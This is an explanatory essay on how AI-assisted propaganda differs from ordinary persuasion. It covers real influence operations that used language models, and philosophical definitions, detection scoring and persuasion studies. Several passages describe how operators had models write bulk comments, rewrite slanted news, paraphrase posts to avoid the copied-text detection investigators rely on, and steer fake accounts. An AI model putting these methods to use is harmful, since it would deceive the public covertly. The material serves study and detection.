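# Telling AI-enhanced propaganda from ordinary persuasion, and how people judge whether a claim is manufactured

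## What is being judged when a claim is called manufactured?

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move a public toward its maker's political ends. The word comes from the Congregatio de Propaganda Fide, a body the Catholic Church set up in 1622 to spread the faith. For a long time the word did not imply trickery. It usually does today, though scholars still dispute whether a message has to be misleading or irrational to count as propaganda. In ordinary persuasion, the audience can see who is trying to change their minds and why, as in a campaign speech or a signed, sincere letter to the editor.

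Much recent research deals with influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to sway a public, often on behalf of a state. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience, regardless of whether the content is true or who spreads it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines them as operations in which the people responsible hide their identity or intentions. Neither definition requires the content to be false or the operation to use AI.

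A manufactured claim looks like the sincere or independent view of its apparent source, but someone produced it to serve a concealed interest. It may well be true. Astroturfing, a familiar example, makes an organised campaign look like independent support from ordinary people.

### Three judgements about one post

A person who calls a message fake may be judging its origin, its truth or its purpose. Judging origin means deciding whether a person or a machine produced the message. Judging truth means deciding whether it is accurate, and judging purpose means deciding who is behind it and what they want from the audience. Everyday language blurs these judgements. For example, "bot" can mean a piece of software, a liar or a paid agent.

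Suppose this post appears in a town's online group: "I'm a nurse with two kids. Our power bill is up $22 a month because of the new data centres. Tell the council to vote no on Tuesday." A real nurse may have typed three angry paragraphs and asked a chatbot to shorten them. In that case a machine wrote the post, but the figure is right and the purpose is plain. Or an employee of a rival developer may have looked up the correct figure and typed the same words by hand. The post would then be manufactured, even though a human wrote it and the price claim is true. Or the nurse may have written every word herself but misread her bill, which would make the post sincere but false. Or a consultancy may have generated it, with an invented figure, for one of forty invented nurses. Most people probably picture this last case when they hear of AI propaganda, but it is only one of eight possible combinations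 of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether a machine wrote the post, whether its claim is true, and whether it is open about who is behind it and why.

The wording is the same in all of them. A reader can check the bill against published prices and guess at the origin from the style, but the evidence of purpose is mostly outside the text. The nurse's identity is hard to classify because "I'm a nurse" is also a factual statement and may be a lie. It is more useful to count a false identity under purpose, because it bears on who is speaking, and to judge truth only by what the message says about the world.

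The invented post has a close real counterpart. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators asked in Chinese for short English comments, written as if by Americans, that blamed data centres and AI for rising household electricity costs. Accounts on X then posted the comments beside links to legitimate news stories about power auctions. OpenAI accepts that the underlying debate is legitimate and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. The company also depends on data centres and has a stake in how the public sees their critics.

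The three judgements are separate, but they can still be statistically related. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check newspaper articles. Of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, 41% contained hallucinations, meaning details that the model had made up. Machine origin is therefore a good reason to check the facts, but it cannot replace the check, because most of the flagged articles contained no hallucinations.

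### Author and purpose

Leaving truth aside, authorship and purpose give four cases.

| | Purpose open | Purpose concealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | A signed essay, in which an economist argues for a tax under her own name | A human troll farm, whose paid staff pose as activists in another country |
| **Machine author, wholly or partly** | An op-ed that a named politician polished with a chatbot | A covert AI-run news site with invented journalists |

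Propaganda does not need a machine author. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, employed a team of 400 people on its operation around the 2016 US election, years before ChatGPT existed. At its height the operation published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Goldstein and colleagues recount that its accounts posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to members of both communities.

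A text also doesn't become propaganda just because a machine wrote it. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles for AI use, 6.4 times the rate for the same papers' news articles. The flagged contributors include Nobel prize winners, US senators and chief executives, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that readers are seldom told about the AI use. Some readers will feel cheated by that, but these writers left out only their use of a tool. Their names appear on the articles, so readers can still look up a senator's political goals, for example.

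A small Florida newspaper ran a column under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes Hoskins as one of seven fictitious authors in an Iran-based operation that used ChatGPT to revise its English articles. The false byline made the column a manufactured claim, since ChatGPT's task of improving the English in a draft was much the same as it would be for an honest guest contributor.

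DC Weekly, a covert site, changed how it produced articles without changing its purpose. It posed as an American news page with fictitious journalists and spread invented stories about Ukraine for a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that the site copied its articles almost word for word from other outlets until 20 September 2023, when it began using a language model to rewrite them. From then on, a typical article called for a different judgement about its origin but the same judgement about its purpose.

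Real cases also don't always fit the table. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operatives appear to have controlled it. The local researchers it recruited seem not to have known this, and much of what the centre published was apparently their own original work. A sincere human author can therefore supply material for a concealed purpose, so judging purpose requires looking beyond the author to whoever commissions and distributes the work.

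The "purpose open" column also includes propaganda. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes foreign-language news sites that a US Special Operations Command programme launched from around 2008. The early sites openly acknowledged their military sponsorship. They were still organised communication in a government's interest, but readers could see whose interest it was and discount the content accordingly. Researchers later found covert accounts alongside openly attributed ones in what looked like a successor to the programme, and readers of the covert accounts could not do this.

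### Where AI comes in

A language model is an AI system that generates text. Given a passage, it estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing and then on examples and feedback that teach it to follow instructions. It can write a condolence letter or fifty indignant comments about a tariff, and the user can specify the language, length, tone and supposed speaker. People use language models for persuasion in four ways: to draft text, to translate and rewrite it, to run fake accounts, and to hold conversations.

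Drafting is the simplest form of manufacture. In one case, which OpenAI connected to a marketing company in the Philippines, the operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about President Marcos and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it to write comments in bulk on each theme, typically of no more than ten words each.

Propagandists can use AI to translate and rewrite existing text. DC Weekly's operators gave a model stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and it returned English versions with the slant they wanted. They carelessly published some of the model's notes to them, including one describing an article's tone as cynical toward the US government and NATO. Rewording also hides repetition. In a "CopyPasta" campaign, many accounts post the same handwritten message to exploit people's tendency to believe what they have heard before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased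 information at scale* examines a newer form, in which AI rewords the message for each post. The change matters to investigators because, as Goldstein and colleagues note, they have often discovered campaigns through copied text.

A model that runs fake accounts produces behaviour as well as text. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, found a commercial operation that gave each of its accounts a political persona and used Claude to decide when they should comment on, like or re-share real users' posts. A like contains no text, so a reader who looks for machine-sounding prose will miss this use of AI.

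Propaganda through conversation was still largely a forecast in 2023, when Goldstein and colleagues listed one-on-one chatbots among the tactics that language models might make possible. Olejnik (2025) showed in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models on ordinary hardware could keep up a political persona. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their assigned ideology more strongly and produced more extreme content.

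A conversation can also serve to collect material. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, investigated The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous site that advertised "independent reporting". Pangram rated 69% of its 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. A "reporter" whom Johnston could not trace had emailed an advocacy group's vice president to request a written interview, and the site's code referred to an "AI interviewer". At least one Harvard professor had already answered questions from Acutus in good faith, and the answers appeared in a machine-written story. Johnston writes for an advocacy publication, and he infers who runs the site from circumstantial evidence. His evidence about how the site works is much firmer, because it comes largely from code that anyone could open in a browser.

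Few campaigns are made entirely by AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps.

### Scoring a judge

Experiments can test how well people make these judgements, but the share of fakes they catch is a poor measure. Researchers instead use signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses. In a test that mixes manufactured and genuine posts, the judge calls each one fake or genuine. A hit is a fake post called fake, and a false alarm is a genuine post called fake.

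The hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) give two separate quantities, discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is how well a judge separates the two kinds of message, apart from any general leaning toward one answer. A rough measure of it is H − F. The standard measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. Response bias is the general leaning toward one answer. Its usual measure is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a judge who leans toward "fake".

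| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Accuracy if half the posts are fake | Accuracy if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 80% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 65% | 42.5% |
| Calls everything fake | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% | 5% |

The judge who calls everything fake catches every fake and would rank first if only hits counted. But this judge's verdicts carry no information because they are the same for every post, and their accuracy equals the base rate, the share of fakes among all the messages in the test. The suspicious judge is a more realistic worry. This person catches more fakes than the careful judge but is worse at telling them apart from genuine posts, with a d′ of about 1.03 against 1.68.

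Something like this pattern appears in real data. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly identified 79.2% of false news items but only 47.2% of true ones, a false-alarm rate of 52.8%. The reported d′ was 0.33 and c was −0.23. The test had only two false items and four true ones, so the leaning toward "fake" is more credible than the exact figures. Training can produce the same leaning. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, most experiments with one popular game about fake news made players more willing to call items false but no better at telling them from true ones.

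Some researchers define hits and false alarms the other way round. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, count a true statement judged true as a hit, so their false alarm is a falsehood that someone believed. They also point out that a person's leaning can vary with the claim, since someone may readily accept congenial claims and hold unwelcome ones to a much higher standard.

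Each of the three judgements also needs its own answer key. Experimenters can easily get one for origin by generating the machine texts themselves. For truth, they can rely on fact-checks, at least where a claim is specific enough to check. For purpose, the key to a real campaign usually has to come from an investigation, a leak or a company's account records, and posts from a covert operation that nobody has exposed will be mislabelled as genuine in the test material.

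## Is there a real line between propaganda and honest argument?

Purpose would be much easier to judge if propaganda differed from honest argument in some way that readers could see in the text. Philosophers and communication scholars have proposed several such differences. They agree about flagrant lies but disagree about selective truth and open advocacy.

Three examples make the proposals easier to compare. First, suppose a war ministry invents an atrocity story and gives it to newspapers as a refugee's testimony. The story might resemble British allegations from the First World War, which, according to *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, included Germans eating babies and impaling children on bayonets. The second example is a health ministry's vaccine poster that shows a grandmother in a hospital bed. Its figures on serious illness are correct, but it omits a very rare side effect, a blood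 clot. The third is a signed op-ed in which the head of a tenants' union argues for rent caps in the name of fairness. She gives her job title and accurate figures, but leaves the best counter-evidence for her opponents to present.

### What the maker intends

Jowett and O'Donnell's long-running textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion* (2015) defines propaganda by its purpose, as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, manipulate what they think and direct what they do, so that their response serves the propagandist's intent. "Deliberate" means planned, and "systematic" means carried out methodically, as governments and companies do through whole departments. Intent matters most, because a persuader, as Jowett and O'Donnell use the word, tries to meet the needs of both sides, while a propagandist acts for selfish ends. The audience may still benefit from propaganda. For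 example, the Voice of America gave listeners behind the Iron Curtain news they badly wanted, which made them a more favourable audience for the United States.

This definition doesn't require propaganda to involve a lie. Jowett and O'Donnell call propaganda white when it names its source correctly and is mostly accurate, and black when it hides or fakes its source and spreads falsehoods. Gray propaganda falls in between. These categories combine two questions, who is speaking and whether the content is accurate, so an accurate message under a false name doesn't clearly fit any of them.

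The war ministry's story is plainly black propaganda. The vaccine poster is harder to classify. It looks like persuasion if the ministry wants fewer people in hospital, but it is white propaganda if the ministry wants to rescue an unpopular minister before an election. The op-ed is hardly systematic on its own, though it might be part of a year-long campaign. The definition is also broad enough that Jowett and O'Donnell count American television coverage of the 2012 Olympics as white propaganda, because it was correct but dwelt on American superiority. They accept that an analyst must do considerable investigation to identify the purpose, since the classification depends on it.

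### A fault in the message

The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross defined propaganda partly by a flaw in the message itself. Her 2002 definition, which *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* quotes and defends, has three parts: an "epistemically defective" message, an intention to persuade a socially significant group, and a political institution, organisation or cause on whose behalf someone sends it. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and evidence. A message is defective if it is false or inappropriate, or if it connects with people's other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way.

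True statements can therefore be defective. In wartime, a national news service may report the battle in which its side lost few soldiers and omit the one in which it lost many. Commands can be defective too, even though they are neither true nor false. About a year before the Rwandan genocide, the politician Léon Mugesera repeatedly told a Hutu audience not to let themselves be invaded. The order presupposed that the Tutsi were foreign invaders.

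*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* adds two conditions. The message must serve direct political ends, since otherwise a school that taught Newton's physics without mentioning Einstein would be spreading propaganda. Its makers must also have known about the defect, or should have known. A politician who carefully studies a climate report in 2022 and repeats its main finding is not to blame for telling his audience something false if scientists overturn that finding in 2087. A Nazi poster designer who believed every word is still to blame, because he should have known better. These conditions are sensible, but they mean that a reader who has found a serious error still has to ask what the maker knew or should have known.

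Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, find Ross's idea of a defect too vague and replace it with a list of methods. Legitimate persuasion offers a fair set of reasons and may also appeal to emotion. Propaganda combines an emotional or other non-rational appeal with either falsehoods and fallacies or facts selected to mislead. In 2020, for example, President Trump correctly said that Covid-19 deaths were at half the level of an earlier peak, but they had also doubled within a month.

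On this view, a message can be fair without being complete. Health officials may leave out a tiny risk of blood clots as long as their case reflects the balance of the evidence. The vaccine poster, including the grandmother, meets this standard, and so does the op-ed if its omissions don't reverse the overall picture. That seems right, because every message leaves something out, but it can be hard to judge whether a message is balanced. Godber and Origgi concede that a reader's politics will probably affect this judgment, citing Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech to the United Nations as an example. People who share a speaker's values tend to read the message generously, while opponents tend to see it as propaganda.

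### An ideal turned against itself

Stanley (2015), in *How Propaganda Works*, compares what a message appeals to with what it would bring about. He calls a message undermining propaganda if it presents itself as embodying an ideal but tends to erode that ideal. One of his examples is the US campaign for strict voter identification laws, which its supporters defended as protecting fair elections. A news organisation that searched public records for 2000 to 2012 found ten cases of voter impersonation among 146 million registered voters. In Pennsylvania alone, 758,000 voters lacked the required identification. Stanley argues that people fail to notice the contradiction because of a flawed ideology, a set of beliefs that resist evidence and get in the way of knowledge.

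Undermining propaganda can be sincere, because the speaker may share the ideology. It can also be true. Stanley imagines a non-Muslim American politician who says "There are Muslims among us" to frighten an audience. The sentence is accurate, so checking it would not help the listeners.

Stanley also recognises supporting propaganda, which advances the ideal it appeals to, but by emotional or other non-rational means. He counts frightening warnings on cigarette packets as an example, and thinks them acceptable in a democracy provided citizens have tacitly allowed a health ministry to warn them this way. The vaccine poster probably belongs in the same category. If rent caps would make housing less fair, the op-ed works against the ideal it appeals to, and Stanley's account oddly makes its honest author a propagandist because of a mistake in economics.

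Maitra (2016) presses this objection in *Propaganda, Non-Rational Means, and Civic Rhetoric* with the example of a politician who sincerely wants to follow the best research. He reads an economist's estimate that immigrants receive nearly 98% of the net increase in wages and benefits due to immigration, which implies that everyone else gains a little too. He takes it to mean that immigrants are costing native workers their wages, and he campaigns on it. People who see the error conclude that social science can prove anything, so he has damaged the ideal he meant to serve. By Stanley's definition, this is undermining propaganda. Maitra calls it incompetence, which presumably needs a different remedy.

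Her solution is that undermining propaganda, too, must work by emotional or other non-rational means. The politician offers an argument, though a terrible one, so he no longer counts as a propagandist. Maitra suggests that an emotional appeal should count as non-rational when the emotion is stronger than the facts warrant. A harrowing advertisement against drink-driving would then not be propaganda if drunk drivers deserve the contempt it arouses. Maitra accepts that, on her account, some climate change denial is not propaganda either, since it works by picking evidence and ignoring the rest. This is a serious drawback, because the tobacco companies' campaign against the science of smoking worked in much the same way, and *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* treats that campaign as a standard case. Asking what the makers knew separates the cases better. A company that picks its studies knows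 what it has left out, whereas the politician has fooled himself, though one can still argue about how careful he should have been.

Two other critics, Brian and Samuel Leiter, warn in their review *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, published in The New Rambler Review, that Stanley's subject is not propaganda in the senses familiar to most readers.

### Propaganda that gives good evidence

Ross and Stanley both connect propaganda with some failure of reason in the audience. In *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, Hyska (2023) argues that this is a mistake and offers two kinds of counterexample.

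"Hard propaganda" is so crude that hardly anyone believes it. Syrian officials called President Hafiz al-Asad the country's "premier pharmacist" and credited him with 99.2% of the vote. The ethnographer Lisa Wedeen reported that neither the people who organised this praise nor those who had to listen to it believed such things. But they learned from it that a state that can fill the newspapers with absurdities, and make citizens repeat them, can probably crush resistance too. In one regiment, a visiting officer ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams, and one after another they described visions of the leader. Syrians who concluded from such displays that dissent was dangerous were reasoning well from good evidence.

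"Propaganda by the deed" comes from nineteenth-century anarchists, who hoped to teach through action the ideas that tired workers had no time to read about. Its best-known forms were assassination and sabotage, but it did not have to be violent. In Berne in 1877, protesters displayed a red flag and the police attacked them. The anarchist Paul Brousse wrote that the scene showed Swiss workers they did not have the freedom they thought they had. Here, too, the audience had good evidence for that conclusion.

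A defender of Ross can answer the Syrian case by saying that the claim about the pharmacist is false, so the message is defective even if its falsity isn't what makes people obey. Berne is more difficult because nothing in the display was false. The defender would have to say it was a protest, not propaganda. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* says this about the civil rights march at Selma, which Stanley classes as an acceptable kind of propaganda. Hyska replies that theorists may narrow a word if they have a reason, but that they need a concept of propaganda for thinking about politics. Irrationality is a condition of one person's mind, and many of its causes and effects have nothing to do with politics.

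Hyska (2021), in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, had already proposed an alternative. In her example, managers facing a union drive hand out pamphlets about similar workplaces where staff tried to organise, the company outsourced the work and the organisers lost their jobs. Hyska stipulates that the stories are true, and that organising would in fact be difficult and risky. She still regards the pamphlets as propaganda because their function is to stop a union from forming. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, she holds that propaganda characteristically creates or destroys group agency, the capacity of people to act together. Acting together is more than doing the same thing at the same time. A hundred people phoning separately can make 500 calls in an hour, but only a group can coordinate what the calls are for.

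Many readers will share Hyska's intuition about the pamphlet, but her account doesn't separate dishonest persuasion from honest persuasion, and she doesn't intend it to. An accurate leaflet that helped the same workers form their union would also count as propaganda, and she thinks some propaganda doesn't need to be resisted.

### What a reader would have to find out

| Account | Atrocity story | Vaccine poster | Signed op-ed | Needed besides the text |
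|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowett and O'Donnell | Yes | Depends on whose needs it serves | Only as part of a planned campaign | The maker's plan and aims |
| Ross, as refined in *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* | Yes | Only if the omission misleads | Only if its omissions mislead | Evidence on the subject, the maker's aims, and what the maker knew or should have known |
| Godber and Origgi | Yes | No, if it reflects the balance of evidence | No, on the same condition | Evidence on the subject and some idea of the maker's aims |
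| Stanley | Yes, if it erodes the ideal it invokes or promotes it by stirring emotion | Yes, but probably acceptable | Only if caps would reduce fairness, or if emotion does the persuading | What the proposal would do to the ideal |
| Stanley, as revised by Maitra | Yes | Only if the fear exceeds the real risk | No, if it relies on argument | Evidence on the subject and on how the message works |
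| Hyska | Probably, since it helps a nation to fight together | Probably not, since each person acts alone | Possibly, if it moves tenants to organise | Which groups it tends to build or break up |

None of these accounts lets a reader identify propaganda from the words alone. Godber and Origgi's account and Maitra's version of Stanley's come closest, because someone who knows the subject well could mark what is false, missing or exaggerated in a message. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition can't be applied at all without facts about the maker, and the refined version of Ross's can't be fully applied without them. Stanley's own definition depends on the social consequences of a policy, which people may dispute for decades, and not on the maker's sincerity or identity. He accepts this and says that accusations of propaganda will always be political.

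### Is argument so different?

Dutilh Novaes (2024), in *The (ir)rationality of propaganda*, takes the more radical view that the contrast between rational argument and propaganda is false because the two are functionally similar. A person who argues in order to persuade is also trying to interfere with what others believe, and argument can itself be coercive. On this view, the opposition between reason and emotion is too contentious to separate argument from propaganda, and the remaining question is which propaganda is morally good and which is bad.

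*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* argues the opposite, that propaganda is always defective. It cites a text-analysis tool that, in a collection of general reading up to the first year of college, placed "nazi", "nazis" and "hitler" closest to "propaganda". This is good evidence that the word has a bad reputation but weak evidence that everything it applies to is defective, since such a collection probably contains a lot of history lessons about the world wars. The paper's more convincing argument is that if protests, petitions and fair public information all count as propaganda, people will need a new word for what the editors of Nazi newspapers did.

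Much of this is a dispute about a word, and readers can follow either usage if they are consistent. But there is also a real difference in how activities change minds, and the objectionable way is usually called manipulation. Godber and Origgi borrow a definition from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Manipulation can also mean covert influence, which works because its targets don't notice it or don't know its purpose. The communication scholar J. Michael Sproule, quoted by Jowett and O'Donnell, similarly described propaganda as mass persuasion in which large organisations conceal both their persuasive purpose and their lack of good reasons.

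A message can be manipulative under one of these two ideas and not the other. A gruesome warning on a cigarette packet doesn't hide its purpose but may cut reflection short. An invented nurse who quotes the correct rise in electricity bills gives readers a fact to reflect on but hides who wants them to consider it.

Covertness has the advantage of suggesting a test, which is whether a message would still persuade people if its maker had to add a line saying who made it, what they wanted and what they had left out. The tenants' leader has already printed most of that line. The vaccine poster would probably lose little of its force if it mentioned a very rare clot. The atrocity story and the nurse would no longer persuade. This is about as principled a line as the literature supports, although it is a matter of degree and separates open influence from covert influence. The test won't identify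 an openly partisan speaker who sincerely believes something false, and it requires guessing how an audience would react to a disclosure nobody has made.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

If purpose is so hard to establish, one might prefer to ignore it. Whether the nurse's bill went up by $22 doesn't depend on who wrote the post. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is a mistake that logicians call the genetic fallacy.

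The objection is right about truth, and also about any argument that readers can check for themselves. Someone who has the published prices and can do the subtraction doesn't need the nurse. But people usually take such posts as testimony, and testimony is worth only as much as its connection with the facts. The reader's question is then how far a report should move them, which depends on how likely the report was if the claim is true and how likely it was if the claim is false:

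new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if true ÷ probability of the report if false)

Suppose a witness would report an event 80% of the time if it happened and 40% of the time if it didn't. This is a poor witness, but the report is twice as likely if the event happened, so it doubles the odds that it did. Now suppose ten such witnesses report the event independently, meaning that, given what really happened, whether one reports it doesn't affect whether the others do. Together, their reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a reader who began at odds of 1 to 100 ends at about 10 to 1 in favour.

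If one author runs all ten accounts, nine of them will repeat the first one's claim whether it is true or false, so those nine reports don't change the odds. All ten accounts together can at most double the odds, as they do when the author is as reliable as one of the witnesses. If the author would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the odds don't change at all.

Readers seldom know which situation they are in. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the strength of the ten reports as evidence, assuming that a single author is equally likely whether or not the event happened.

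| What the reader believes about the ten accounts | Odds multiply by | Probability of the event, starting from about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly ten independent witnesses | 1,024 | 91% |
| 1% chance of a single author | 28 | 22% |
| 50% chance of a single author | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| Certainly a single author, as reliable as one witness | 2 | 2.0% |
| Certainly a single author who would post it regardless | 1 | 1.0% |

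Even a 1% suspicion that one author runs all ten accounts weakens their evidence surprisingly. If the event never happened, ten independent witnesses of this quality would all report it only about once in 10,000 times, whereas one author with ten accounts would do so 40% of the time. So when ten weak sources agree perfectly, even a small suspicion can make a single author the better explanation. The same suspicion would weaken reports from more careful witnesses less, but a reader usually can't tell how careful the person behind an unknown account is.

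Propagandists knew the value of making their sources look independent long before social media. Before the United States entered the Second World War, British intelligence subsidised a New York radio station whose rules allowed it to broadcast only material that had already appeared in the American press. Jowett and O'Donnell recount that the British planted stories in friendly newspapers and then quoted them on the air. A listener who had also read the paper seemed to have two independent sources for a story, but the British had supplied both.

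A speaker's purpose can matter even when every statement is true, because it affects what they leave out. Suppose researchers run 20 studies of a useless treatment, each with a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one comes out favourable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so an advocate for the treatment would be able to cite a real favourable study accurately 64% of the time. A neutral reviewer who picked one study at random would have a favourable one only 5% of the time. The same citation therefore deserves less weight when it comes from the advocate. This also applies to chatbots, which can persuade with facts.

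The arithmetic is the same whether the single author types the posts by hand or uses a language model. Exposing a claim as manufactured doesn't show that it is false. If all forty nurses were invented, their posts no longer count as testimony, and the likelihood of the $22 figure depends on the published electricity prices.

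## What has AI changed in the making of propaganda?

Language models may change how much one author can publish, how varied the posts look and how persuasive each one is, but they don't change how much evidence ten posts from the same author provide. Researchers tested persuasiveness first.

### Machine text against real propaganda

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the strongest language models available. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared its writing with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, Goldstein's team gave GPT-3 one or two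 sentences with the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of the style. GPT-3 wrote three versions on each topic, 18 in all.

Each of the 8,221 American respondents read articles on two of the six topics. For the other four, they read nothing and said how far they agreed with a one-sentence statement of each topic's main claim. These answers were the baseline.

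| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| Improved prompt, best of three versions | 52.7% |

A little human help closed most of the gap between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda. In one variation, a person read the 18 articles and removed two that didn't make the intended claim. In another, the researchers stated the claim in clear English and corrected the example articles, whose mistakes suggested that the writers were not native speakers. After either step, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

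The 52.7% figure warrants more caution because the researchers chose the "best" version after seeing which one won the most agreement. The highest of three measured scores is usually partly due to luck, and the original articles had no such advantage because there was only one per topic. To make the same choice, a propagandist would have to test drafts on an audience first.

The experiment measured agreement immediately after reading, among people who might never have come across such an article on their own. Many probably had no view on Saudi money for the wall, and opinions on more familiar issues may be harder to change. The comparison between machine and human writers is also out of date, since far stronger models now exist, and Goldstein and colleagues expected newer ones to do at least as well. The original human-written propaganda also set a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers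 found it trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

An experiment like this can't show whether working propagandists gain anything from a model. DC Weekly, the Russian operation's fake American news site, offers better evidence because it changed its method while researchers could still recover its output. Researchers at Clemson University downloaded almost all of its posts before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023. Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

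Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied most of its articles from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After it switched to rewriting articles with AI, a web search for a sentence from one of them found no match. The facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story that another outlet had published the same day. One of the first AI-rewritten articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

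The operators also had the model score possible source stories for importance, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite. A Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax authority, for example, received 75. Most of the rewritten articles were probably background, meant to make the site look like a working newsroom when it published an invented story. One such invented story claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and it spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

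After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before it. The site had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so output probably grew because the operators had many more suitable articles to work from. Before they used AI, they could copy only stories that already had the right slant, which limited the site to a few very partisan sources. With a model, they could add the slant to stories that lacked it.

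The site's subjects also changed. Wack and colleagues used a classifier that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a description fits an article. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused these increases, but they remained after the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine.

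Their measure of variety is less convincing. They estimated the share pᵢ of each of 28 topics in every article and calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this shows only that individual articles became more mixed on average. A site that published half its articles purely on guns and half purely on football would score zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics.

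To test whether the rewritten articles were less persuasive, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, drawn at random from ten rewritten articles and ten older ones. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible either way. This doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally persuasive, especially with only ten articles of each. It is still a strong result for the model, because the older articles were mostly written by professional writers of partisan news.

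The site's production changed close to when it adopted AI, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI was the only cause. The operators may have hired staff, received more money or set new targets in the same weeks, and the lull before the switch suggests that they were already reorganising. A similar site that never adopted AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't have one. The survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers decided which articles each person read, although the two sets of articles still came from different sources. The study did not measure whether the larger output reached a larger audience.

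### What the models write when asked for propaganda

DC Weekly's operators wanted articles that could pass as news. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, instead asked three models for "propaganda-style messaging" on claims from 1,000 news articles. They trained one classifier to detect propaganda and others to detect particular rhetorical techniques in single sentences. The first classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. They used the technique classifiers to compare the models' articles with propaganda written by people.

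| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More than humans | More than humans | More than humans |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More than humans | More than humans | More than humans |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | More than humans | More than humans |
| Appeals to fear | 4 times as much | No reported increase | Twice as much |
| Name-calling | About the same | About a third as much | About half as much |

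The models' propaganda was more emotional and patriotic than human-written propaganda, and two of the three models used fewer insults. But the prompt used the word "propaganda", so the models may have been imitating how people expect propaganda to sound. An operator who wants an article to pass as news has good reason to ask for something calmer.

The technique classifiers also react more to individual words than to how the sentence uses them. They flagged "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. A war report could leave out a lost battle without using any of the five techniques. Jose and colleagues suggest that emotional language may explain why machine-written propaganda persuades, but they didn't test this on readers.

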